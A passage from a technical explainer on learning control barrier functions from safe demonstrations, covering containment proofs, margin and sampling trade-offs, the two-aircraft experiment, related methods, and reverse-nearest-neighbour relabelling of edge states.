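$$q(x) = \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x) + g(x)u_i\big) + \alpha(h(x)).$$

At the recorded state, $q(x_i) \ge \gamma_{\text{dyn}}$ by constraint. Let $L_q$ be the Lipschitz constant of $q$, and let $\epsilon \le \gamma_{\text{dyn}}/L_q$. Every $x$ in $\mathcal{D}$ lies within $\epsilon$ of some recorded state, since that is how $\mathcal{D}$ was built, and therefore

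$$q(x) \ge q(x_i) - L_q\,\|x - x_i\| \ge \gamma_{\text{dyn}} - L_q\,\epsilon \ge 0.$$

So the driver's steering at $x_i$ also meets the rate condition throughout the ball around $x_i$. With a margin of 0.2 and a constant of 4, a ball of radius 0.05 is just small enough. The recorded action only proves that the filter's program has a solution, so the filter doesn't have to copy the driver.

Training a classifier on states alone omits this step. Earlier in 2020, Srinivasan and colleagues had proposed using a support vector machine as a barrier function. Robey and colleagues object that its training does not ensure that some action can keep the system inside the region it labels safe.

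The rate condition also affects what the driver should record. Close to the shell, $h$ slopes down towards the outside, so a recorded motion away from the shell makes the gradient term positive and the condition easy to meet. A recorded motion towards the shell makes the term negative, so $h$ has to be large at that state, which is hard with negative labels nearby. The paper advises experts to demonstrate how to move away from danger, and in the two-variable problem the data include runs that start near each edge of a ring and head back into it. Recordings of the driver correcting a drift are therefore more useful than further hours of steady driving. Machines with strong actuators have an advantage because they can turn inwards more sharply.

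### What the theorem guarantees

If the nets are fine enough and the function meets every constraint, then

$$\bar{\mathcal{D}} \subseteq \mathcal{C} \subset \mathcal{D} \subseteq \mathcal{S},$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the learned safe set, $\mathcal{S}$ is the geometric safe set, and $\bar{\mathcal{D}}$ is the union of the balls around those recorded states that carry the safe margin. The filter can keep $\mathcal{C}$ forward invariant. Suppose the car starts in $\mathcal{C}$. To leave $\mathcal{D}$ it would have to pass through the edge of $\mathcal{D}$, which belongs to the shell, and $h$ is negative there. But $h$ starts at zero or more, and under the rate condition it can't cross zero. The car therefore stays in $\mathcal{D}$ for as long as the filter runs.

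The theorem defines $\mathcal{C}$ only within $\mathcal{D}$ and the shell. Beyond the shell there are no constraints, and the fitted function may well be positive on the verge. This doesn't affect a car that starts in $\mathcal{C}$ and obeys the filter at every instant, but if a gust pushes the car past the shell, the filter evaluates $h$ at the new state and may treat it as safe. A real filter also updates only at intervals. At ten updates a second and a sideways acceleration of 2.94 m/s², the car's sideways speed can change by 0.29 m/s between two updates, almost six times the width of the example's shell.

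Robey and colleagues add that $\mathcal{D}$ itself can be made forward invariant, which the rate condition alone does not establish. In the part of $\mathcal{D}$ where $h$ is negative, the condition makes $h$ rise. The system could still leave $\mathcal{D}$ while $h$ rises from −0.2 to −0.1, if $h$ equals −0.1 on part of the edge. The condition is enough for $\mathcal{C}$ because $h$ is at least zero inside $\mathcal{C}$ and negative along the whole edge of $\mathcal{D}$.

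The choice of state variables also matters, because $\mathcal{C}$ is bounded and the system never leaves it. If the car's state included the distance travelled since the start, every moving car would eventually leave any region built from finitely many balls, and no function could satisfy the constraints. Using position relative to the lane avoids this problem.

The guarantee also depends on checks after training. A neural network is usually trained to minimise the loss with the three penalty terms, and that loss can be small while a few shell points still score above their limit. The proof fails at each such point. The developer therefore has to compute $L_h$ and $L_q$ for the fitted function, test the inequalities at every point, and refit with other settings if any fails. This is manageable when $h$ is a weighted sum of fixed cosine functions, for which the paper derives explicit bounds.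 If $\alpha$ is also linear and the Lipschitz bounds are left for the later check, the fitting problem is convex and standard solvers find its best solution.

Lipschitz constants are much harder to find for neural networks. Computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard, and the quick bound, the product of the norms of its weight matrices, is very loose. $L_q$ also depends on how fast the network's gradient changes, and Robey and colleagues knew of no general method for estimating that except sampling the trained function, which can miss the steepest point.

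### The assumption that the balls are safe

The last link in the chain above, $\mathcal{D} \subseteq \mathcal{S}$, is an assumption. The proof shows that the learned safe set lies inside the balls, so it guarantees safety only if the balls are safe.

The requirement allows the balls to contain states that are already lost. Take a recorded state 0.6 m to the right of centre, sliding right at 1.2 m/s, from which the driver could still recover. A ball of radius 0.1 around it includes the state at 0.69 m and 1.24 m/s, where the car needs 0.26 m to stop its slide and has only 0.21 m. That state is in the geometric safe set because the car is still in the lane. If all the conditions hold, the filter can keep the car inside $\mathcal{D}$, and hence in the lane, forever from any state in $\mathcal{C}$, so the lost state cannot be in $\mathcal{C}$ and the fitted function must be negative there. The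 rate condition thus excludes the lost states from $\mathcal{C}$, provided that no ball reaches over the lane line.

The method does not correct a ball that reaches over the line. Suppose the driver once stopped the car sideways at 0.85 m, which is 5 cm inside the line. A ball of radius 0.1 around that state extends to 0.95 m, and the shell begins beyond that, so the function may be positive at 0.92 m, which is 2 cm over the line. This can happen even when every net is as fine as before, every Lipschitz check passes, and the theorem's proof that $\mathcal{C}$ lies inside $\mathcal{D}$ is correct.

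Robey and colleagues consider the assumption easy to satisfy, by reducing $\epsilon$ or leaving out recorded states that are too close to the boundary of $\mathcal{S}$. That is true if the developer knows where the boundary is. With a painted line at 0.9 m, a program can measure each recorded state's distance to the line and drop the one at 0.85 m. It can't do this when nobody has written down the safe set, as in Yang and Sibai's example of tailgating. A run without an accident shows that each recorded state was some distance from failure, but not that the distance was at least $\epsilon$.

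A developer without a written safe set must therefore assume that the driver always kept a clearance of at least $\epsilon$ from any failure. This assumption replaces the list of candidate regions as the prior knowledge required by the older theory of learning from inside examples. It can be much milder than assuming that the safe set is convex, because balls smaller than the driver's clearance leave out the pothole that a convex hull would cover. A smaller $\epsilon$ makes the assumption more plausible, but it also shrinks $\mathcal{D}$ and may split it into disconnected pieces.

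The assumption also depends on units. The ball combines metres and metres per second in a single distance, so if a developer logs sideways speed in kilometres per hour instead, the same $\epsilon$ covers a speed range 3.6 times smaller. Someone has to decide how many centimetres towards the line are as dangerous as a given amount of sideways speed, because the recordings do not contain this information.

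Later papers from the same group keep the construction and the assumption. *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data* (2020) extends the balls to systems that both move continuously and jump, placing one set around states recorded in continuous motion and another around states recorded at jumps. Lindemann and colleagues treat a car whose state has to be estimated from camera images. The centre of each ball is then an estimate whose error they can only bound, so a state recorded inside the lane can produce a ball centred over the line. They list $\mathcal{D} \subseteq \mathcal{S}$ as an additional requirement. They also note that the shell cannot be sampled efficiently in general, and in practice they relabel some recorded states at the edge of the data as unsafe.

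### A hole in the middle of the safe set

In the drifting driver's ring, the inner band labels a state as unsafe if the car is nearly centred and hardly moving sideways. This confines the learned safe set to the ring, so the filter lets the car weave or hold a line 0.3 m off centre, but never lets it drive straight down the middle.

Robey and colleagues call such labels "perhaps counter-intuitive" and show when a developer may drop them. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the hole, a part of the geometric safe set outside $\mathcal{C}$. Suppose every continuous path from $\mathcal{F}$ out of the geometric safe set passes through $\mathcal{C}$. Then a system that starts in the hole may move freely there, because it must enter $\mathcal{C}$, where the filter takes effect, before it can leave the geometric safe set. They call a barrier function used in this way a control barrier filter, since the learned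 set filters every path out of the hole. For the car, any path in the plane of position and speed from the centre to the line must cross the ring, so the developer can delete the inner band of unsafe points and keep the outer one.

The argument needs two facts that the demonstrations don't supply. One is that the hole is safe. Recorded positions that pass a pothole on both sides surround it just as the ring surrounds the centre of the lane, and nothing in the data distinguishes the two cases, so someone has to look at the road to tell them apart. If the developer drops the unsafe labels around the pothole, the filter may let the car drive into it.

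The other is that the learned set encloses the hole in every state variable at once. A ring is enough in a plane, but with three variables a path can leave the ring's middle at right angles to it, so the learned set would have to close up like the skin of a ball. With the four lane-keeping variables of Ames and colleagues, the driver would need to have covered every combination that surrounds the centred state. A developer who deletes labels based on a two-variable plot could open a way out that the plot does not show.

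### Two aircraft

The main experiment applies the technique to two simulated aircraft that fly towards each other and must stay at least 0.5 apart as they pass. The state consists of two position coordinates and a heading for each aircraft, six numbers in all. The controls are each aircraft's speed and turn rate. Speed ranges from 0.1 to 1.0, so neither aircraft can stop in the air, and the turn rate is at most 1.0 in either direction.

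Robey and colleagues collected two sets of demonstrations. For the first, they used a controller that repeatedly plans a short way ahead, combined with a barrier function that Squires and colleagues had derived by hand for this problem. They ran it from 400 random starting states and stopped each run once the aircraft were far enough apart. For the second, people flew both aircraft in a browser-based simulator, with no controller to help them.

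A complete shell around these flights would label aircraft that are far apart as unsafe, because the recordings end there. Shielding makes those labels unnecessary, since any path from far apart to a collision passes through the distances in between. The learned set therefore needs a boundary only on the side facing the collision, and the experiment places unsafe points only on that side.

However, those points were sampled from regions defined by the distance between the aircraft, not from a layer around the demonstrations. In the shorter conference version, Robey and colleagues say only that they sampled safe and unsafe states uniformly. In the longer version, the unsafe points are all the states in which the aircraft are at most 0.55 apart (1.1 times the collision distance of 0.5), and the safe points are states in which they are between 1.5 and 2.5 apart. Sampling the unsafe points required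 knowing the collision distance, which collision-free flights do not contain. If the points are spread evenly over relative position, about 83% of the unsafe ones are actual collisions, and the rest lie in a rim 0.05 wide. The network thus learned from correct labels of known failures. Robey and colleagues treated the human-flown data set the same way.

The known distance is not enough to identify every unsafe state. Two aircraft 0.6 apart and flying head-on are outside the region labelled unsafe, but they cannot avoid coming within 0.5 of each other, because even at their lowest speed they close the gap faster than they can turn away. The labels do not determine the sign of $h$ between 0.55 and 1.5, so the rate term on the recorded flights has to place the sign change far enough out. This part of the function therefore depends on the demonstrations.

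In the test, the aircraft started at opposite points of a circle of radius 1, facing each other, so the planning controller alone would have made them collide. With either learned function in the filter, they avoided each other from every starting position. The hand-derived function, which was used to produce the first set of demonstrations, also kept them apart but let them pass closer together, so the learned functions were more cautious.

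The geometric safe set cannot be forward invariant, because it contains the head-on pair at 0.6. The paper nevertheless takes these flights as experimental validation that it is. The flights support only the claim that the filters worked from the starting positions tried, which were all 2.0 apart and well inside the range labelled safe. The theorem adds no support for the aircraft, because the paper reports checking the theorem's conditions only for the two-variable problem, not for the aircraft network.

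The result is good evidence that demonstrations can teach a network when to begin turning, given a correct label for what counts as a collision. It is much weaker evidence for the shell itself. To repeat the experiment for tailgating, a developer would first need an equivalent of the number 0.5, which the driver cannot supply.

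## How margins and sampling density set the size of the learned set

The containment proof for the shell shows that the learned set lies inside $\mathcal{D}$, but not how much of $\mathcal{D}$ it covers. A few tiny patches would also satisfy the proof, and a filter built on them would override the driver almost all the time. How much of $\mathcal{D}$ the learned set covers depends on the two margins, how steeply $h$ may fall, and how densely the recorded states and synthetic unsafe points cover their regions.

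### Why safe and unsafe points need room between them

Take a recorded state $x_s$ and a synthetic unsafe point $x_u$. The fitted function must be at least $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ at one and at most $-\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$ at the other, and it can change by at most $L_h$ per unit of distance, so

$$\gamma_{\text{safe}} + \gamma_{\text{unsafe}} \;\le\; h(x_s) - h(x_u) \;\le\; L_h\,\|x_s - x_u\|.$$

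Some of these pairs are at most $\epsilon + \bar\epsilon$ apart, because any point on the edge of $\mathcal{D}$ lies within $\epsilon$ of a recorded state and, since it belongs to the shell, within $\bar\epsilon$ of an unsafe point. Within that distance, $h$ has to drop by the sum of the margins.

The proofs, however, need $h$ to be fairly flat. The shell argument requires $L_h\,\bar\epsilon < \gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$, and a matching argument for the safe states requires $L_h\,\epsilon \le \gamma_{\text{safe}}$. Adding the two gives

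$$L_h(\epsilon + \bar\epsilon) < \gamma_{\text{safe}} + \gamma_{\text{unsafe}},$$

which contradicts the drop that the close pairs demand. Robey and colleagues say that the constraints may be incompatible. If every recorded state carries the safe margin and both slope limits apply, they always are. Larger margins don't help, because multiplying $h$ by ten multiplies the margins and $L_h$ by ten and leaves the conflict where it was.

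Their remedy is to drop the safe label from recorded states that lie too near the shell. The states that keep it are

$$\bar X_{\text{safe}} = \Big\{x_i \;:\; \|x_i - x_j\| \ge \frac{\gamma_{\text{safe}} + \gamma_{\text{unsafe}}}{L_h} \ \text{ for every unsafe point } x_j\Big\}.$$

The distance on the right is the width of the *buffer*, the strip in which $h$ may fall from one margin to the other. A recorded state inside the buffer must still meet the rate condition, but its score may be positive or negative.

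The formula is slightly circular because it uses the steepness of a function that the developer has not fitted yet. Lindemann and colleagues choose a desired $L_h$ in advance. A small value gives a smooth function and a wide buffer, which they acknowledge shrinks the invariant set. A large value narrows the buffer but requires finer nets. It also tends to make the rate condition change faster from place to place, in which case the driver has to record more densely too.

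### The part of the region that must survive

The labels that remain give a lower bound on the learned set. Let $\bar{\mathcal{D}}$ be the union of the balls of radius $\epsilon$ around the states in $\bar X_{\text{safe}}$. Any $x$ in $\bar{\mathcal{D}}$ lies within $\epsilon$ of some such state $x_i$, so

$$h(x) \;\ge\; h(x_i) - L_h\,\|x - x_i\| \;\ge\; \gamma_{\text{safe}} - L_h\,\epsilon \;\ge\; 0.$$

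Every state in $\bar{\mathcal{D}}$ is therefore in the learned set.

In the drifting driver example, the ring runs from 0.20 to 0.40 on the plot of position against speed, both spacings are 0.05, the unsafe margin is 0.3, and $h$ changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. The lower bound requires a safe margin of at least $5 \times 0.05 = 0.25$, so the buffer is $(0.3 + 0.25)/5 = 0.11$. If the developer puts the unsafe points in the middle of each shell band, at 0.175 and 0.425, only swings with a radius between 0.285 and 0.315 keep their safe label, although the driver recorded swings from 0.25 to 0.35. If the developer puts the unsafe points on the edges of the ring, no recorded state keeps its label.

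Since $L_h(\epsilon + \bar\epsilon)$ is less than the sum of the margins, the buffer is always wider than $\epsilon + \bar\epsilon$. It comes closest to that bound when the margins are in the same proportion as the spacings. Recording more states takes driving time, while adding unsafe points takes only computation, so a developer can narrow the buffer without new recordings by spacing the unsafe points more finely. If they are spaced five times more finely, at 0.01, an unsafe margin of 0.06 is enough, the buffer falls to 0.062, and swings between about 0.26 and 0.34 keep their label. In two dimensions, a shell of the same width then needs about 25 times as many unsafe points.

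If a driver records only one line through a bend, the minimum buffer removes the safe label from every recorded state, however often the computer logs the state. The balls form a tube of radius $\epsilon$ around the path, so each recorded state is $\epsilon$ from the side of the tube and at most $\epsilon + \bar\epsilon$ from an unsafe point. The lower bound on the learned set is then empty, although the learned set itself can still be nonempty. For example, if $\alpha(h) = h$ and the run closes on itself, the rate condition requires the average of $h$ along the run to be at least $\gamma_{\text{dyn}}$. To guarantee that the learned set contains any particular region, the driver has to record neighbouring runs that spread out in every state variable, including speed.

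### A ring in a much larger safe region

The two-variable test of Robey and colleagues is simple enough to check these quantities against a fitted function. Each variable follows

$$\dot{x}_j = -x_j + (x_j^2 + 1)\,u_j,$$

and the geometric safe set contains the states where both variables are at most 1. The problem sets no limits on the controls, so a controller can push either variable down at any moment and keep the system anywhere in that set. The true safe set is then the whole geometric safe set, and every safe state that the fitted function rejects is a false unsafe.

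The demonstrations circle the origin at radii of 0.267, 0.300 and 0.333, with 80 recorded points on each circle. Further runs start at radius 0.467 and move inwards, or start at 0.133 and move outwards. The safe margin of 0.1 applies only to the states on the three circles. The unsafe points lie on circles of radius 0.1 and 0.5 and have a margin of 0.3. The recorded states are spaced at $\epsilon = 0.0167$ and the unsafe points at $\bar\epsilon = 0.0333$.

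The gap between the outermost safe circle and the outer unsafe circle is 0.167, and the inner gap is the same. For $h$ to fall by 0.4 across either gap, its slope must reach at least $0.4/0.167 = 2.4$. The slope can be at most $0.1/0.0167 = 6$ under the lower bound and must be below $0.3/0.0333 = 9$ under the shell argument. The Lipschitz constant must therefore lie between about 2.4 and 6.

Within that window, the constraints allow the area of the learned set to vary by a factor of three. With a slope of up to 6, $h$ must stay positive within $0.1/6 = 0.017$ of a safe circle and negative within $0.3/6 = 0.05$ of an unsafe one. The outer edge of the learned set can therefore lie anywhere from 0.35 to 0.45, and the inner edge anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25, which gives a ring with an area between 0.19 and 0.57. The preference for the function with the smallest norm determines where in this range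 the area falls.

| Region | Inner radius | Outer radius | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed for any slope up to 6 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Learned set | about 0.23 | about 0.40 | 0.33 |
| $\mathcal{D}$, the region around the demonstrations | about 0.13 | about 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Square of side 2 centred on the origin | | | 4 |

The learned set covers just over half of $\mathcal{D}$. The geometric safe set has infinite area because it has no lower limits, and the learned set covers only 8% of the part inside the square. Most of that loss comes from the limited region the demonstrator visited, and the margins and spacings roughly halve what is left.

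Different margins would probably have kept more of it. Swapping them, so that the safe margin is 0.3 and the unsafe margin 0.1, narrows the slope window to between 2.4 and 3 and requires $h$ to stay nonnegative for at least 0.1 beyond each safe circle. The guaranteed ring runs from 0.17 to 0.43 and has an area of 0.50. The containment proof still holds. Only a new fit could show whether a function can stay within so narrow a window and also meet the rate condition. Lindemann and colleagues add that a developer may set the margins separately for each data point.

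Robey and colleagues checked a slightly weaker condition on the fitted function than the theorem requires. They used the size of the gradient at each sample point as the local Lipschitz constant, but $h$ can be steeper between the points. The difference is probably small because the samples are closely spaced and the function is smooth.

They then asked the filtered system to follow circles of various radii. At radius 0.3, inside the learned set, it reproduced the expert's motion. When asked to follow the other circles, it moved into the learned set instead, even from starting points well outside $\mathcal{D}$. Robey and colleagues present this as a sign that the smoothness of $h$ carries over to states nobody demonstrated. That interpretation is fair when a disturbance has pushed the system away from the learned set. But any circle with a radius below 1 is safe in this problem, so the filter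 would also stop an operator from following one of those other circles when doing so was harmless.

### More state variables

A buffer of fixed width removes a larger share of the region as the number of state variables grows. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, with recorded states spread evenly through it. With a buffer of 0.1, the states that keep their safe label fill a ball of radius 0.9, which has $0.9^n$ of the volume, or 81% in two dimensions, 53% in six and 12% in twenty. The $\epsilon$-balls around those states recover some of the lost volume. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the guaranteed set can reach a radius of 0.95, which is 36% of the volume in twenty dimensions.

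A buffer of 0.1 corresponds to spacings of about 0.05 for both nets, and the number of points needed at that spacing grows much faster with dimension than the loss does. A ball of radius 0.05 fills a fraction $0.05^n$ of the unit ball, so the driver must record at least $20^n$ states. In two dimensions that is 400 states, or 40 seconds at ten states a second. In the six-dimensional two-aircraft problem it is 64 million, or 74 days of recording with no state repeated. In twenty dimensions it is about $10^{26}$.

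To keep 81% of the volume in twenty dimensions, the buffer would have to shrink to about 0.0105. The spacings would then be about 0.005 each, and the minimum number of recorded states would rise to about $10^{46}$.

Generating enough synthetic unsafe points also takes much more computation in twenty dimensions. A shell 0.05 thick around the unit disc has a tenth of the disc's area, but a shell of the same thickness around the twenty-dimensional unit ball has 1.65 times the ball's volume.

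Robey and colleagues give the same growth, $(r/\epsilon)^d$, for a region of diameter $r$ in $d$ dimensions. They call it undesirable, but point out that demonstrations concentrate on the part of the state space where desirable behaviour happens, which makes $r$ much smaller. A smaller $r$ helps but doesn't change the exponent, and there is a limit to how concentrated the demonstrations can usefully be. If they lie close to a thin surface, as a consistent driver's tend to, the region extends only about $\epsilon$ to either side of it and no state keeps its safe label.

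### Fewer samples away from the edge

A net does not have to be equally fine everywhere. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, treat a system that moves in steps, where the rate condition compares $h$ now with $h$ one step later. At each sampled state $x$ with next state $x^+$, they check the condition with some room to spare:

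$$h(x^+) \ge (1-a)\,h(x) + \delta.$$

They want to conclude that a weaker condition, $h(x^+) \ge (1-\bar a)\,h(x)$ with $\bar a > a$, holds at every state in the set. Here $a$ is the share of its value that $h$ may lose in one step. Deep inside the set $h$ is large, so the difference between the two conditions is large too, and a sampled state can vouch for neighbours further away. (They write $h$ with the opposite sign.) At depth $h$ the spacing may be as wide as

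$$\frac{\delta + (\bar a - a)\,h}{L_h\,(L_f + 1 - \bar a)},$$

where $L_f$ is the Lipschitz constant of the system's one-step motion.

In the two-variable example, $\delta$ is 0.01, $a$ is 0.2 and $h$ reaches about 1. The Lipschitz constants are 1.69 for $h$ and 1.43 for the motion. With $\bar a = 0.4$, the formula allows a spacing of about 0.003 at the edge and 0.06 at the deepest point. Checking the whole set at the edge's spacing took between 2.1 and 2.8 million samples, depending on $\bar a$. Dividing the set into bands that get thinner towards the edge, each with its own spacing, reduced the number to between 112,000 and 274,000. Bands of equal depth saved fewer samples.

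These are still large numbers for two variables, and Mulagaleti and Del Prete note that their bound grows exponentially with the dimension. They also estimate $L_f$ as the largest ratio found among sampled pairs of states. This can underestimate the true constant but not overestimate it, so the certificate is somewhat weaker than the formula implies.

A computer can choose such samples freely because it has a model of the system and a controller to test. Recordings of a careful driver, however, contain few states along the edge of the set, where coverage needs to be densest.

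### Barrier functions made of flat pieces

Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, let the spacing vary during the fit. Each data point is a single step, recorded as a state, an action and the state that followed. They join the sampled states into a mesh, which in two dimensions consists of triangles, and make $h$ linear on each triangle. The values at the corners then determine $h$ everywhere, so an optimizer can choose those values directly, with the barrier condition as a hard constraint at every corner. A neural network with ReLU activation is also piecewise linear, but training it by gradient descent usually turns the barrier condition into a penalty.

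With the sign convention used so far, the constraint on triangle $i$ is

$$h(x^+) > \kappa_i\,h(x) + b\,L\,c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the triangle's longest side, $L$ the Lipschitz constant of the system and $b$ a cap on the slope of $h$. The last term covers the error between the corners. Because it depends on the triangle's own size, the mesh can be coarse where the condition has room and fine where it is tight, whereas a net has a single spacing for the whole region.

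The optimizer also chooses the factor $\kappa_i \ge 0$ for each triangle. Where $h$ is negative, a large $\kappa_i$ makes the right side very negative, so the constraint has almost no effect. The method can therefore find the safe set and the barrier function together, without prior labels for the states inside the permitted region.

The method's unsafe examples are real transitions. If the step from a mesh corner leads out of the permitted region, $h$ must be negative at that corner. The developer therefore has to know the permitted region and sample transitions throughout it, including from states where leaving the region is already unavoidable. The careful driver's log contains no transitions from such states. The method also needs a Lipschitz constant for the system and a mesh. Standard methods struggle to build meshes beyond six dimensions, although Strong and colleagues cite a recent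 one that reaches 17.

The error term also shrinks the set. At the edge of the set $h(x)$ is zero, so $h$ at the next state must exceed $b\,L\,c_i$, which puts that state strictly inside. In the lane problem, full steering at the edge of the largest set only holds $h$ constant, so the method could certify only a somewhat smaller set that leaves some steering in reserve.

The experiments used few samples. A linear system took 441 on an even grid, and 453 when the algorithm started from a coarse grid and added points where needed. A nonlinear system on a square of side 2 took 10,201. Strong and colleagues did not run a net-based method on the same systems, so their claim to need less data rests on the argument about local spacing. For a linear system with a control input, the set the algorithm found came close to the largest possible one.

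### Enlarging a barrier function made by hand

Another way to enlarge the learned set is to start from a barrier function that is correct but too cautious. Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2022), in *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function*, write the new function as $h = \hat h + \Delta$, where $\hat h$ is the cautious, hand-made function and $\Delta$ is a neural network. The safe term of the loss penalizes $h$ where it falls below the distance to the constraint boundary. When safe data outnumber unsafe data, the loss also includes the average of $\Delta^2$, which discourages large corrections.

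This addresses the problem that a constant function fits the safe data perfectly. The hand-made function is already negative at the unsafe states, so a network that changes it as little as possible should keep it negative there. But Dai and colleagues average $\Delta^2$ over the safe states only, so this term does not penalize a large correction at an unsafe state. The correction stays small there only if the network generalizes that way from the safe data.

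Besides safe trajectories, the method needs an accurate model, the constraint that defines failure, and a second controller that plans ahead within that constraint. During training, the system runs under the current version of $h$, and every so often a simulation looks ahead from the present state. If the simulated run reaches an unsafe state, the computer stores it as unsafe data and the planning controller takes over, so the real system never has to fail. For tailgating, a developer could hand-write a barrier with a generous three-second gap and collect safe driving at two seconds. The recordings would justify extending the set to two seconds but wouldn't show how much further it could safely extend.

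Dai and colleagues first tested the idea on a point moving along a line, with a speed limit of 3. Their hand-made function was $2 - \dot{x}$, which enforces a limit of 2. After training, the learned limit was close to 3 over most of the range. It was off near positions −15 and 0, where the runs started and ended and the data contained no speeds near 3. The weight on unsafe data was zero in this test, so the result came from the safe trajectories and the penalty on $\Delta$. But the safe term had $3 - \dot{x}$ as its target, so the loss already contained the correct limit.

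The other test balanced a ball on a tilting beam, with limits of 0.75 on the beam's angle and −2.5 on its rate of turn. The hand-made function used an angle limit of 0.5, and this time the loss included simulated unsafe states with a weight of 2. Dai and colleagues show runs that stayed within the limits, even when they changed the constant in the rate condition after training, but they do not prove that the learned function is a valid barrier. The unsafe term also has a flaw as printed. Its target is the larger of the distances to the two limits. For a beam tilted to 0.8 and not turning, that target is +2.5, so the loss would allow a positive score for a state that breaks the angle limit.

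## Finding the edge inside the data (2020 to 2024)

A shell of unsafe points has to surround the demonstrations, and with many state variables that takes more points than any computer can generate. For their lane-keeping car, Lindemann and colleagues instead take the unsafe points from the demonstrations. They find the recorded states at the edge of the data, relabel them as unsafe and keep the rest as safe.

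*Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data*, an earlier paper from the same group, shows a case where sampling was still practical. One of its systems is a bouncing ball with two state variables, height and speed, and a speed limit of 2. The experiment used 5,000 safe states, laid out evenly near the limit, and 4,560 unsafe points on a grid along the edge of the layer around them. Generating the unsafe points did not require dropping a ball too fast. With two variables, such a layer is a strip that a short program can follow. Lindemann and colleagues say that a grid or random draws work when the layer has a simple shape, or when a program can quickly test whether a point lies in it.

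### Counting reverse neighbours

The relabelling rule builds on the idea, which Xia and colleagues used in a 2006 data-mining paper, that a point at the edge of a cloud is a near neighbour of few other points. The computer first measures the distance between every pair of recorded states and lists the $k$ nearest neighbours of each one. It then counts how many lists each state appears on:

$$R(x_i) = \text{the number of recorded states } x_j \text{ that have } x_i \text{ among their } k \text{ nearest}.$$

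The states that list $x_i$ among their nearest neighbours are its *reverse nearest neighbours*. If $R(x_i)$ is at or below a cut-off $\eta$, the state becomes a synthetic unsafe point.

Suppose the recorder has logged twelve lane positions, 10 cm apart, from 55 cm left of centre to 55 cm right, and the developer chooses $k = 4$. The left half of the lane gives these counts, and the right half mirrors them.

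| Position (cm) | Its four nearest neighbours | Positions that list it | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| −55 | −45, −35, −25, −15 | −45, −35 | 2 |
| −45 | −55, −35, −25, −15 | −55, −35, −25 | 3 |
| −35 | −55, −45, −25, −15 | −55, −45, −25, −15 | 4 |
| −25 | −45, −35, −15, −5 | −55, −45, −35, −15, −5 | 5 |
| −15 | −35, −25, −5, 5 | −55, −45, −35, −25, −5, 5 | 6 |
| −5 | −25, −15, 5, 15 | −25, −15, 5, 15 | 4 |

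With a cut-off of 2, the rule correctly relabels the positions at −55 and 55 cm as unsafe and leaves the other ten safe. The barrier function must now be positive at 45 cm and negative at 55 cm, so it crosses zero between those positions.

The outermost position has no neighbours on its outer side, so only positions further in can list it. It also has to fill its own list from further in, which is why the positions at 15 and 25 cm have higher counts than those next to the centre. The average count is always exactly $k$, because each state lists $k$ others. (In the published pseudocode each state also lists itself, since its distance to itself is zero. A setting of 5 there has the effect of 4 here, with one added to every count.)

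### Choosing k and the cut-off

The cut-off is useful only within a narrow range. Raising it from 2 to 3 also relabels the positions at ±45 cm. Raising it to 4 adds those at ±35 cm and the two at ±5 cm, so the function would have to be negative in the middle of the lane.

The right cut-off also depends on $k$. With $k = 2$, a cut-off of 2 relabels ten of the twelve positions and leaves only those at ±35 cm safe. With $k = 10$, the two end positions have a count of 5 and all the others have 11, so any cut-off from 5 to 10 finds exactly the two ends. The larger $k$ seems better for these data, but it compares each position with almost the whole lane and would miss any detail inside it.

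The choice becomes harder with more state variables. Suppose an hour of driving gives 36,000 states that fill a ball evenly, and $k$ is 200. The 200 nearest neighbours of a state then occupy 1/180 of the volume. With two state variables, they extend a distance of about 7% of the ball's radius from the state, and 14% of all states are that close to the edge. With four, they extend 27% of the radius, and 72% of states are that close. Most states are then missing some neighbours on one side, so the counts fall gradually towards the edge and the cut-off determines how thick the unsafe layer is.

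More data makes the layer thinner, because a fixed number of neighbours then lies closer to each point. *Boundary Detection Algorithm Inspired by Locally Linear Embedding* (2024) analyses another detector that uses each point's nearest neighbours. The detector's edge score is nonzero only in a strip along the boundary of the region, and under stated conditions on $K$ and the sample size, the strip narrows as the sample grows. The score may fall off at different rates along different parts of the boundary, so a single threshold can select a strip of uneven width.

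### Rare states and gaps

A real driver's positions are not evenly spread. Suppose six of the twelve recorded positions lie within 5 cm of the centre, at ±1, ±3 and ±5 cm, and the other six come from occasional drifts, at ±15, ±25 and ±35 cm. With $k = 4$, the nearest neighbours of each central position are all central too, so the central positions add nothing to the drifts' counts. The positions at 15 and 25 cm on each side have a count of 2, and the one at 35 cm has a count of 1. The cut-off of 2, which found only the two ends before, now relabels all six drifts and leaves a safe region that ends between 5 and 15 cm from the centre.

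The count therefore responds to rarity as well as position. *The Solar System Notification Alert Processing System (SNAPS)* (2024), which looks for unusual asteroids, uses the same count to rank outliers, treating a point as more likely to be an outlier the fewer lists it appears on. An outlier can lie in the middle of the safe set. For a car, the rare states include those where the driver corrects a drift, which are the most useful recordings for the rate condition, so the developer has to record enough corrections that they are no longer rare.

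A gap in the data also produces low counts. Suppose the driver passes a pothole on the left in one run and on the right in another, and the recorder logs six positions from −75 to −25 cm and six from 25 to 75 cm. With $k = 4$, each position's neighbours are all on its own side. The positions at ±75 and ±25 cm each have a count of 2, and the other eight have 5. The cut-off of 2 relabels the outer ends and the two positions beside the pothole, as the developer wants. But the counts would be identical if there were no pothole and the driver had just not used the middle of the lane in those two runs. The inner edges would then be false, and the filter would stop the car from driving straight down the centre.

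Increasing $k$ to 10 and the cut-off to 5 corrects the error in the drifting example, where the rule now relabels only the positions at ±35 cm. In the pothole example, the same settings relabel only ±75 cm, so nothing pushes the function below zero in the gap and the learned safe set can include the pothole. As with the hole in the drifting driver's ring, someone has to look at the road to know which setting is right.

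### What relabelling costs and saves

The driver visited all the relabelled states safely. If the demonstrations contain no state from which the car was bound to fail, every relabelled state is wrongly labelled unsafe, and the training loss trains the network to reproduce that error. The method still applies the buffer, so safe states close to a relabelled one also lose their safe label.

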